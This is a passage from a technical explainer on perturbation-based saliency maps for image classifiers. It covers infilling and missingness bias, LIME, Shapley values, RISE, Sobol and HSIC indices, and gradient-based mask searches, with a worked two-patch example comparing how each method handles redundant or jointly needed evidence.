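By this measure, the older infiller produced less natural images than plain colour did. This casts some doubt on the view that infilling works because it keeps images natural, at least for LIME's masks, which hide many irregular regions at once. LaMa's low distance is also ambiguous, because an infiller that restored every hidden object perfectly would get a distance close to zero but would be useless for finding out what the network relied on.

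Lindl and colleagues tried the simpler method of filling hidden regions with a flat colour. On one test image, a photograph of a band-aid, they used eight rules for choosing the colour, including black, the average of the image and the average of the neighbouring regions. None of the resulting maps ranked the band-aid first, but the map made with LaMa did. Flat colour fails when it resembles what it hides, or when the outline of the region reveals the object.

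### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, now produce the most convincing fillings, but they are slow. LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images for one map, so Lindl and colleagues settled for LaMa. DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds to fill a 512-pixel image, so even it would need about 15 minutes for the 4,356 positions of Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding window.

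*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to drone images. According to Lindl and colleagues, it first outlines objects with a segmentation model, then removes or replaces either the objects or the background. This changes a few meaningful regions instead of hundreds of squares, so the diffusion model's slowness matters less, but someone has to decide in advance which objects to test. The paper also cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The question there is unusually clear: how would the score change if this tissue were healthy? A fill that restored the lesion would therefore be an error.

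*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to test maps. It fills in the patches that a map ranks highest and checks whether the classifier now assigns the image to what was its second choice. It replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often reaches the second class by adding another object. It uses only selected classes, because Stable Diffusion cannot draw some of the finer categories in ImageNet. Steering the filling towards another class measures how easily the region can become something else, rather than how much the class score depended on it.

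With an ordinary convolutional network, it seems sensible to make one map with a flat colour and another with generated content. Flat colour tends to exaggerate a region's importance by adding edges that were not in the image, and a good infiller tends to understate it by restoring what was there. A region that stands out in both maps is more likely to be important than one that stands out in only one.

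### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the filling itself affects predictions, an effect they call *missingness bias*. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (196 patches for a 224 by 224 image) and removed more and more patches, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they blacked out the removed patches.

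With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original content, as measured by the distance between labels in WordNet, a database of related words. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them changed the predictions less, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in images they had blurred completely.

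One study compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a type of network that can process an image with patches missing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a *token*, which includes the patch's position. Its later layers relate the tokens to one another and accept any number of them. Deleting a token hides its patch, and the other tokens keep their positions. A convolutional network can't omit patches this way because its filters slide over a complete grid.

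The transformer mostly kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were removed, and when the prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, instead of deleting tokens, it still did much better than ResNet-50, so part of its advantage comes from the type of network. Deleting tokens improved it further.

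The bias also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filling colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed barely more than random ones. They then blacked out the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking changed the prediction no faster than a random ranking or one made for a different network. For the transformer, the LIME ranking made for it changed the prediction fastest. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly with one another only because there was no colour to choose, so their agreement is not evidence that they are faithful.

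*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same bias in medical images. Masking regions other than the tumour pushed predictions towards "healthy", although the tumour remained visible. An occlusion map for such a classifier would mark harmless tissue as evidence of a tumour, because covering that tissue lowers the classifier's tumour score.

Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. This greatly reduced the bias, and LIME's rankings for the retrained network then did better than random ones. But retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and it produces a different network, whose maps need not explain the original. Training with missing patches is a good option for someone who is still building a classifier. Retraining the transformer in the same way changed its behaviour very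 little, which suggests that it could already handle incomplete sets of tokens reasonably well.

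## How do methods that sample random masks build a map?

Sampling methods hide several randomly chosen regions at once and work out each region's importance from how the class score varies between masks. Some masks hide two copies of the same evidence together, so these methods can detect redundancy that covering one square at a time misses. LIME, Shapley estimation and RISE all work this way. They differ in how they draw the masks and how they turn the scores into one number per region.

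### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the network's behavior near one image with a weighted sum that a person can read.

1. Divide the image into d *superpixels*, connected groups of similar pixels.
2. Hide a random set of superpixels and run the network on the result. Repeat this n times.
3. Give each altered image a weight π, which is larger the more of the original remains visible.
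4. Find the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

   Σ π(z) × (f(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)²

   where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and f(z) is the class score of the altered image.
5. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

In one example, the Inception classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, to which it gave a probability of 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake is understandable.

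Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default settings of the LIME software. It makes 1,000 altered images, leaves each superpixel visible with a probability of one half, and computes the weight from the visible share v of the superpixels:

π = exp(−(1 − √v)² / 2ν²)

The *kernel width* ν is 0.25 by default. At this width, an image with half of its superpixels visible has a weight of 0.50, and one with none visible has a weight of 0.0003.

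The weights are meant to keep the explanation local, but the default sampling rarely produces images close to the original. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, the default segmentation gave about 60 superpixels per image. When each of 60 superpixels has an equal chance of being visible or hidden, about 97 percent of the altered images have between 22 and 38 visible. The method in the original paper first draws the number of visible superpixels at random, which produces nearly complete images more often.

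Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out what LIME converges to as the number of altered images grows. With a very wide kernel, which weights all images equally, the coefficient of superpixel j is

β_j = 2 × (average score when j is visible − average score over all masks)

With the default width, LIME's five top superpixels on Inception-v3 had an overlap of 0.35 with the five that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Overlap is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two or three of the five were the same. Chance would give about 0.05. LIME ran the network 1,000 times for this and Integrated Gradients needed 20 gradients, so Integrated Gradients gives a rough preview of a LIME map with much less computation.

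### Shapley values

Suppose there are M regions, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i, its average contribution over all orders of revealing the regions, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

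The direct way to estimate each region's average effect on the score is to reveal the regions in many random orders. For each order, we start with everything hidden, reveal the regions one by one, and record how much the score changes at each step. A region's estimate is the average of its changes across all the orders. For 49 regions, 1,000 orders take 49,000 forward passes, plus one for the image with everything hidden.

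Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one changes its weights. Their method, *KernelSHAP*, gives a mask with s visible regions the weight

π = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of masks with s visible regions. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, so the fitted sum must match the network exactly on those two images. The Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between the two scores.

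KernelSHAP gives the most weight to very different masks from LIME. With 49 regions, a mask drawn according to these weights is 12.5 times as likely to show exactly one region as exactly 24. About 23 percent of draws show either one region or all but one.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the network's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows or stays the same in every setting. They call LIME's weights heuristic because those weights do not guarantee these properties. The proof gives anyone who wants all three properties a good reason to prefer Shapley values, but it does not show that a single number per region is a good summary.

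*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes every possible mask. That is feasible for 10 regions, which have 1,024 masks, but not for 49. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that estimates from sampled masks still converge to the true values, and that every mask helps to estimate all M values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders on both decision trees tested. Convolutional networks are very different from decision trees, but the advantage of reusing every mask should still apply.

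KernelSHAP often draws masks with only one region visible or only one hidden. With 49 regions, there are only 98 such masks, so it draws many of them repeatedly. Weighting each mask by how often it came up adds noise. The software described in *shapr* (2025) removes some of this noise by computing each weight from the mask's known probability, given that it came up at least once. This requires no extra forward passes.

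### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid both superpixels and regression. They define a pixel's importance as the average class score over the random masks in which that pixel is visible:

importance of pixel λ = E[ f(image × M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

M is a random mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, so multiplying by it turns the hidden pixels black. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

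importance of pixel λ ≈ Σ f(image × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ) / (N × p)

where p is the probability that a pixel is visible. The map is thus a sum of the masks themselves, each weighted by the score that it left.

To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues randomly keep or hide each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. They use a coarse grid because hiding single pixels independently would produce speckle, which can change the score for reasons unrelated to the content. The resulting masks have soft edges that do not always fall in the same place. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

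In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" marked the black sheep and the map for "sheep" marked the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. The maps are consistent with this, but confirming it would require checking the training data.

RISE and LIME are more similar than they appear. Ignoring the soft edges of the masks, RISE's value for a pixel is the average prediction when that pixel is visible, as Covert and colleagues also show. With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficient is twice that average minus a constant, so the two methods would rank regions identically if they used the same regions and the same filling. In practice they differ mainly because RISE uses a shifting grid and fills hidden areas with black, while LIME uses superpixels and fills hidden ones with their average colours.

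### The two patches again

The toy network with patches A and B has only four masks, so all of these values can be worked out exactly.

| Method | A if either suffices | A if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.5 |
| RISE, for an irrelevant patch | 0.75 | 0.25 |

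With two patches, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. If either patch suffices, A raises the score by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, A raises the score by 0 when it comes first and by 1 when it comes second. The average is one half in both cases, so the Shapley value credits redundant evidence that occlusion misses, but it does not show whether the network needed one patch or both.

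The linear fit with equal weights has the same weakness. In both versions, the average score is 0.5 higher with A visible than with A hidden. The fitted sum predicts a score of 1.25 for the complete image if either patch suffices and 0.75 if both are needed, but the true score is 1 in both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits and showing this to the user. Here the sum would account for two thirds of the variance in both versions, which would indicate that the patches interact but not how.

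LIME's default weights change the answer completely when the image has only two superpixels, because the blank image is the only one that reveals the redundancy and its weight is 0.0003. LIME then effectively becomes occlusion. If the same two patches, A and B, lie among 58 irrelevant superpixels, their coefficients are about 0.49 and 0.51. A quarter of the altered images then hide both patches, and these images have ordinary weights because many other superpixels are visible. The same kernel width can therefore have quite different effects on coarse and fine segmentations. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out more generally that each choice of weights produces a different kind of average.

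RISE distinguishes the two versions, giving A a value of 1 in one and 0.5 in the other. But an irrelevant patch also gets a value well above zero, the average score over all masks, so A stands out from it by only 0.25 in either version. Plotting programs usually stretch the values to fill the colour scale, which makes A and B bright and the irrelevant patch dark in both maps, so the two maps look the same.

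RISE's map also depends on how much of the image the masks leave visible. If each patch is visible with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, A scores only 0.01 higher than an irrelevant patch when either relevant patch is enough, and 0.09 higher when both are needed. RISE then rarely hides both relevant patches at once, so it misses duplicated evidence almost as much as occlusion does.

A researcher who suspects that two regions in a map work together can find out how by running the network with both hidden, with each hidden alone, and with neither hidden. This takes four forward passes, while building the map takes thousands.

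### How many masks are enough?

A map built from random masks has sampling error. Suppose the class score varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2. If RISE uses 4,000 masks, a given location is visible in about 2,000 of them, so its average score has a standard error of 0.2 / √2,000, or about 0.0045. With 100 masks, it is visible in about 50, and the standard error is 0.2 / √50, or about 0.03. A true difference of 0.02 between two locations would be fairly clear with 4,000 masks but too small to distinguish from noise with 100. Halving the error requires four times as many masks.

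RISE's formula adds error because it divides by the expected number of masks that show the location, N × p, rather than the actual number. With 4,000 on-or-off masks and an average score of 0.5, this roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.0045 to 0.009. Dividing by the actual number would remove the extra error without any more runs of the network.

For LIME with 1,000 images, each superpixel is visible in about 500 and hidden in the rest. With the same spread of scores, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.013. If several superpixels have coefficients within 0.01 of one another, the top five superpixels highlighted can easily change between runs. LIME weights the samples by their closeness to the original image, and unequal weights reduce the number of images that effectively determine the fit, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise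 because of this weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) more plausibly treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge if one uses enough images. The number that guarantees this grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. For 60 superpixels and the default kernel width, that product is about 10⁴⁰. The bound is far higher than necessary in practice, since their runs with 1,000 images of handwritten digits gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. It still suggests that finer segmentations and narrower kernels need more images.

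Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measured how quickly RISE converges on 500 ImageNet photographs. They compared each map's ranking of locations with the ranking in a map made from 10,000 forward passes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. The correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 passes and only 0.73 after 7,000. A RISE map made with the recommended number of passes may therefore still differ noticeably from its final ranking. The correlation may be low partly because background locations have almost equal importance, which makes their order nearly arbitrary and of little interest.

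Petsiuk and colleagues reported much smaller differences between runs. They scored maps with *deletion* and *insertion* curves, which plot the class score as pixels are removed or added in order of importance. Over three runs on ResNet-50, the average area under the deletion curve was 0.1076, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. But this is an average over a large set of images, so errors in individual maps largely cancel out. They also showed several noisy maps and said these occur especially when objects vary in size.

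A simple way to check a map is to run the method twice with different random masks. Even if the two maps agree, another method may produce a different one. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Using more masks cannot remove this disagreement, because the methods compute different quantities.

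### Superpixels

LIME can only assign importance to the regions it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain the prediction.

How superpixels divide an object also changes its importance. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it crosses p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel. The total therefore shrinks as p grows, although they describe this as an even division of the importance. With five superpixels, each gets about 0.06, for a total of about 0.31, whereas Shapley values would be 0.2 each and add up to 1. A superpixel that contains only a sliver of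 the shape gets as much as one that contains most of it.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images. The regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Those selected with Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas people had marked as relevant, and those selected with Compact-Watershed agreed most. This is a reason to try more than one algorithm, but it doesn't establish that Compact-Watershed gives more faithful maps, because the network may not have used the areas people marked.

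*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise, zebra stripes and partly hidden objects can all produce misleading superpixels, so it lets the user draw the regions by hand. A doctor asking about a skin lesion could then test the whole lesion as one unit. But what the map can show then depends on what the user expects to matter. If the network relies on a ruler next to the lesion and nobody outlines the ruler, this might go unnoticed.

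*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* combines fine and coarse regions. It starts from 64 superpixels, groups neighbouring ones, and tests the groups singly and in pairs before returning to the fine regions. The paper's reason for testing groups first is that small regions can break up evidence that only works as a whole, but it acknowledges that a coarse group can mix parts of the object with background. No single region size avoids both problems, so a LIME map seems more trustworthy if its main features remain when the segmentation changes.

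### Getting more out of the samples

Fel and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the variation in the score each region causes. A region's *first-order Sobol index* is the share of the variance that it explains by itself. Its *total Sobol index* also includes every interaction between that region and others:

total index of i = E[ variance of the score when only i changes ] / variance of the score

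To estimate this, the method draws two sets of N masks. For each region, it copies the first set, replaces that region's values with those from the second, and records how much the scores change. The masks can partly dim a region, and their values come from a sequence that spreads them more evenly than random sampling would. With N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, the calculation takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes, about half as many as RISE uses for ResNet-50.

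The Sobol method's gain over RISE is more impressive in stability than in deletion scores. In the convergence test, the Sobol ranking reached a correlation of 0.80 with its 10,000-pass version after 1,000 passes and 0.97 after 7,000, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for RISE. Fel and colleagues also report slightly lower (better) deletion scores than RISE on all four networks they tested, but the difference on ResNet-50 was small (0.121 against 0.127).

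For the two-patch network with on-or-off masks, patch A has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3 in both versions. The gap between the indices shows that A interacts with something else, but not whether the patches are redundant or both necessary.

A Sobol index also has no sign, so a region that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a variant that takes its sign from occlusion. This variant brings back a flaw of occlusion. If either of two patches is enough to sustain the class score, occluding patch A alone doesn't change the score, so A's sign and importance are both zero.

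Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced variance with a more general measure, the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. It compares the joint distribution of two quantities with what it would be if they were independent. In this case the quantities are whether a patch is visible and what score the network gives. If the patch's visibility has no effect on the distribution of scores, the true HSIC is zero. From p random masks, the estimate is

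HSIC ≈ trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

K records which pairs of masks both hide or both keep the patch, L records how similar their scores are, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC uses the same p masks for every patch, whereas the Sobol method needs extra masks for each one. Novello and colleagues report that HSIC was up to eight times as fast as the best earlier methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs, and that its maps were as faithful by their measures.

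HSIC can also measure the interaction between two patches, as the score of the pair minus the two separate scores. This needs no further forward passes, so testing every pair takes only some extra arithmetic. In the paper's example, a puma's whiskers mattered only in combination with other parts. This is useful for finding groups of patches to examine more closely, but HSIC scores have no sign either, and A and B get the same scores in both versions of the two-patch network. Exchanging visible with hidden and 1 with 0 turns one version into the other, and this exchange does not change the HSIC scores.

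### Sampling combined with deconvolution

Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, used randomly altered copies of an image to choose which feature maps to visualise. They made 50 copies by multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1, and recorded the activity inside the network for each copy. They ranked the feature maps in each layer once by how closely their activity rose or fell with the network's output, and once by how steady their activity stayed. They then used deconvolution to project the top five in each layer back to the pixels.

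This makes deconvolution more practical, because a network has far too many feature maps to inspect by hand. But 50 copies is a small sample for the first ranking. Two unrelated quantities measured on 50 copies typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, so among hundreds of feature maps a few will probably seem related to the output by chance. The noise is also slight, so the method, like a gradient, measures the effect of small changes to the image. It doesn't test what happens when part of the image is missing.

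Lengerich and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people. They checked by hand whether the selected patches contained part of a person. For the steady feature maps, 96 percent did, and for the maps related to the output, 93 percent did. Simpler rankings based on a single image scored between 91 and 94 percent. The test used only five images with 35 patches each, so the difference between 96 and 94 percent is three or four patches.

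### Learning where to sample

Unlike the methods so far, TRACE, the other method in *A Good Initialization*, uses the scores of earlier masks to draw new ones. It draws masks with exactly k regions visible, keeps those with the highest class scores, and makes the regions often visible in them more likely to be visible in the next round. It returns the single best mask it found instead of an average over all the masks.

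For the two-patch network with k = 1, if either patch suffices, TRACE would return A or B, chosen arbitrarily, with a score of 1. If both are needed, no one-patch mask would score above 0, and TRACE would find the pair only with k = 2. The best mask's score therefore distinguishes the two versions of the network, but a reader who saw only patch A highlighted would not learn that B alone also suffices.

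## What is gained by searching for the best mask?

A mask search uses the network's response to each mask to choose the next one, whereas occlusion tests masks fixed in advance and most sampling methods test random masks. The search returns one region that meets a stated goal, such as the smallest region that keeps the class score high. TRACE searches by drawing many masks and keeping the best. Other searches follow the gradient, because a computer could not try every combination of even 49 squares. One backward pass shows how a slight change anywhere in the mask would affect the score, so these searches can adjust hundreds of mask values at once.

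### Deleting the evidence or preserving it

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value m between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). Values in between blend the pixel with its replacement, usually a blurred copy of the image. They define two searches:

deletion: minimise λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(masked image)

preservation: minimise λ × Σm − f(masked image)

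Here f is the class score and λ is a penalty per pixel. Deletion means finding the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, and preservation means finding the smallest region that is enough to maintain it.

The two regions can look very different. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, ran both searches on a photograph of seals. The preserved region was a small piece of one seal's face with whiskers, and the classifier still gave "seal" a probability of over 90 percent. The deleted region was much larger, because it had to cover all the evidence for seals.

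The toy network with patches A and B shows why:

| Search | If either patch suffices | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion hides | A and B | A or B |
| Preservation keeps | A or B | A and B |

If either patch suffices, hiding only A leaves the score at 1, so deletion has to hide both. Running both searches therefore distinguishes the two versions of the network, which Shapley values could not do. But each "or" in the table marks a tie between masks, and a search that returns one mask does not show that another is equally good.

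The starting point decides such ties, and it can also make a search fail. Let a and b be the visibility of patches A and B, and suppose either patch suffices, so that the score is a + b up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.1, a deletion search minimises an objective that is 0.2 when both patches are hidden and 1 when neither is. But a search that starts with both fully visible never moves, because the score has zero gradient when either patch is dimmed slightly, while the penalty for hidden pixels increases. If the search starts from a = b = 0.4, further dimming lowers the score, and the search correctly hides both patches.

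Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by starting the search with a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove 99 percent of the score. The search then mostly restores pixels it did not need to hide. When hiding either of two objects would lower the score enough, this starting mask probably biases the search towards the one nearer the centre.

A preservation search on the same network has even more solutions. Keeping only A gives a loss of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the loss is the same for keeping only B or leaving each patch half visible. From the intact image, gradient descent dims both patches equally and stops when each is half visible. From a = 1 and b = 0.2, it stops at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which a reader would take to mean that only A mattered.

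*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) deals with ties by looking for several sufficient regions in one image. It divides the image into patches, keeps those that an existing attention map ranks highest, and uses *beam search* to build up several combinations of them in parallel. A combination is minimal if it reaches a threshold score and no smaller part of it does. If it keeps two combinations, the search could return A and B as separate explanations. It can still miss patches that the attention map ranks too low to include.

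### Masks that fool the network

Searching for a mask by following the gradient carries a risk that sliding a square over the image does not. If the mask's value can be set independently at every pixel, the mask can become an *adversarial perturbation*, a slight pattern that changes a network's output although a person can barely see it. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat, although the photograph looks almost the same with the mask applied.

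Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image each add 0.01 to a logit and the other half each subtract 0.01. Dimming the whole image by 1 percent leaves the logit unchanged because the effects cancel. Applying the same dimming only to the pixels that add to the logit lowers it by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.5. The resulting mask is a fine speckle spread over the whole image, and it does not show which object the network recognised.

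Fong and Vedaldi found cruder artefacts too. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp shapes in the sky instead of hiding the pole that the network had recognised. They therefore changed the deletion objective to

λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ|difference between neighbouring mask values|³ + average of f over small random shifts

and searched as follows:

1. Start with the central circle on a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values.
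2. Enlarge the mask eightfold, blur it, and shift it against the image by 0 to 3 pixels.
3. Blend the image with its blurred copy and run the network.
4. Send the gradient back to the 784 mask values and adjust them with Adam, a standard optimiser.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of 300 iterations.

Each change makes speckle harder to use. In the coarse mask, one value controls a block of about 64 pixels, so most of the small effects in the calculation above cancel within the block. The random shifts (*jitter*) penalise patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the pixels. The smoothness term penalises rapid alternation. With λ₂ = 0.01, a checkerboard on the coarse mask adds a penalty of about 15, while lowering a probability can offset at most 1. The smoothness term also gives the masks soft edges, because a step from 0 to 1 adds 0.01 between two neighbouring values but only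 0.0025 if it is spread over two steps.

To check that the masks did not depend on fine patterns, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, turned them into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The class score fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with a constant colour, noise or blur. This is good evidence that the mask's location mattered more than its exact texture, although it does not rule out artefacts in individual images.

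### What the search found

Fong and Vedaldi's main results all come from the convolutional network GoogLeNet. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon. Hiding the spoon by hand lowered the probability more than hiding the jar of sauce. They suggest that spoons are more common than jars in the training images for this class, and the images they looked at seemed to support this. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850. A search makes such disagreements easy to settle, because anyone can edit the image and run the network again.

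They also drew boxes around the regions marked by several methods and measured how large a box had to be to suppress the score. The boxes from their own method were the smallest on average at every level of suppression from 80 to 99 percent. The search was built to achieve roughly this, so the result is better evidence that the optimiser works than that the maps are faithful.

The method did worse at finding whole objects. On about 20,000 photographs from the COCO data set, the highest point of its map fell on the right object 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for occlusion and 27.9 percent for always choosing the centre of the image. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the maps often missed very small objects, and attributed this to the terms for size and smoothness. These terms prevent adversarial speckle, but they therefore also limit how small a piece of evidence the search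 can find.

### Fixing the size of the mask

Choosing λ₁ and λ₂ is awkward because the terms they weight have no common unit. There is no natural way to decide how many hidden pixels a fall of 0.1 in the class score justifies, and different weights give different masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, removes this choice by fixing the area. For a given share of the image, it looks for the smooth mask that leaves the highest class score. It repeats the search at areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and reports the smallest area whose score reaches that of the intact image. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi call the result an *extremal perturbation*.

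To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones. Suppose a mask has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and half of it should be visible. The sorted values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1. The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.30. This penalty pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, wherever they lie in the image. The penalty has a weight too, but it is so large that the area comes out nearly exact, and the weight's precise value hardly matters.

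Smoothness no longer needs a weight either. Each value in a coarse mask becomes a soft-edged disc in the full-sized mask, which takes the larger value where discs overlap. The full-sized mask cannot change more sharply than the edge of a disc, so it cannot contain fine speckle.

In the toy network, the smallest sufficient area is half the image if either patch suffices and the whole image if both are needed. The area penalty also rules out the half-visible patches, but it does not break the tie between A and B. Because the search starts with everything visible, the values for A and B are equal, and which patch it shows could depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the program sorts equal numbers.

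Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi state that no smaller mask can reach the same score. That would follow if the search always found the best mask of each size, but a gradient search can stop at a worse one. The search also tests only six areas, so the "smallest" mask is the smallest of those six. At 1,600 steps per area, the search takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, compared with 300 for the earlier method and 4,000 forward passes for RISE on VGG-16.

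Searching for the best mask gives a modest gain in accuracy. The test measured how often each map's highest point fell on the object in 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC data set. Grad-CAM, the third method here, weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and needs only one backward pass.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% |
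| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% |

Comparing masks of different sizes also shows how evidence builds up. For 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images, larger masks never scored lower than smaller ones, up to the smallest sufficient area. But this test is fairly easy to pass. If the sufficient area is 20 percent, it compares only the masks of 5 and 10 percent. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole image, so a mask chosen to maximise a score can exaggerate the evidence as well as isolate it.

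### Better starting points

A search without gradients can reveal regions one at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most. This *greedy* search fails when regions raise the score only in combination. If regions A and B are both needed and the other 62 are irrelevant, revealing any single region leaves the score at 0, so the first choice is a guess.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* uses either TRACE or CoPAIR to give the greedy search a better start. CoPAIR, the paper's own method, tests coarse groups of regions singly and in pairs. On the convolutional network ResNet-101, starting from TRACE raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.841 to 0.848 for correctly classified images, while CoPAIR lowered it slightly. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, CoPAIR raised the area from 0.668 to 0.704 on the convolutional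 version, and TRACE raised it from 0.843 to 0.868 on a transformer version. The total number of forward passes fell on all three networks.

TRACE worsened the deletion scores on both convolutional networks, raising the area under the deletion curve from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on the convolutional CLIP. This is probably because TRACE by default maximises only the score of the regions it keeps. If two patches are each sufficient for a high score, keeping either one preserves the score, but removing only one leaves it high. Improving a mask for preservation or deletion may therefore make it worse for the other.

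### Training a network to draw the mask

Dabkowski and Gal replaced the search for each image with a second network that draws the mask in one pass. They trained it on 250,000 ImageNet photographs to minimise

λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × area − log f(image inside the mask) + λ₃ × f(image outside the mask)^λ₄

so that the region has to be both sufficient and necessary. With their values λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, even a probability of 0.01 left outside the mask costs about 1.3, which pushes the generator to remove nearly all the evidence. In the toy network, this objective selects both A and B in either version. It avoids the arbitrary choice between them, but the mask no longer shows whether one patch would have been enough.

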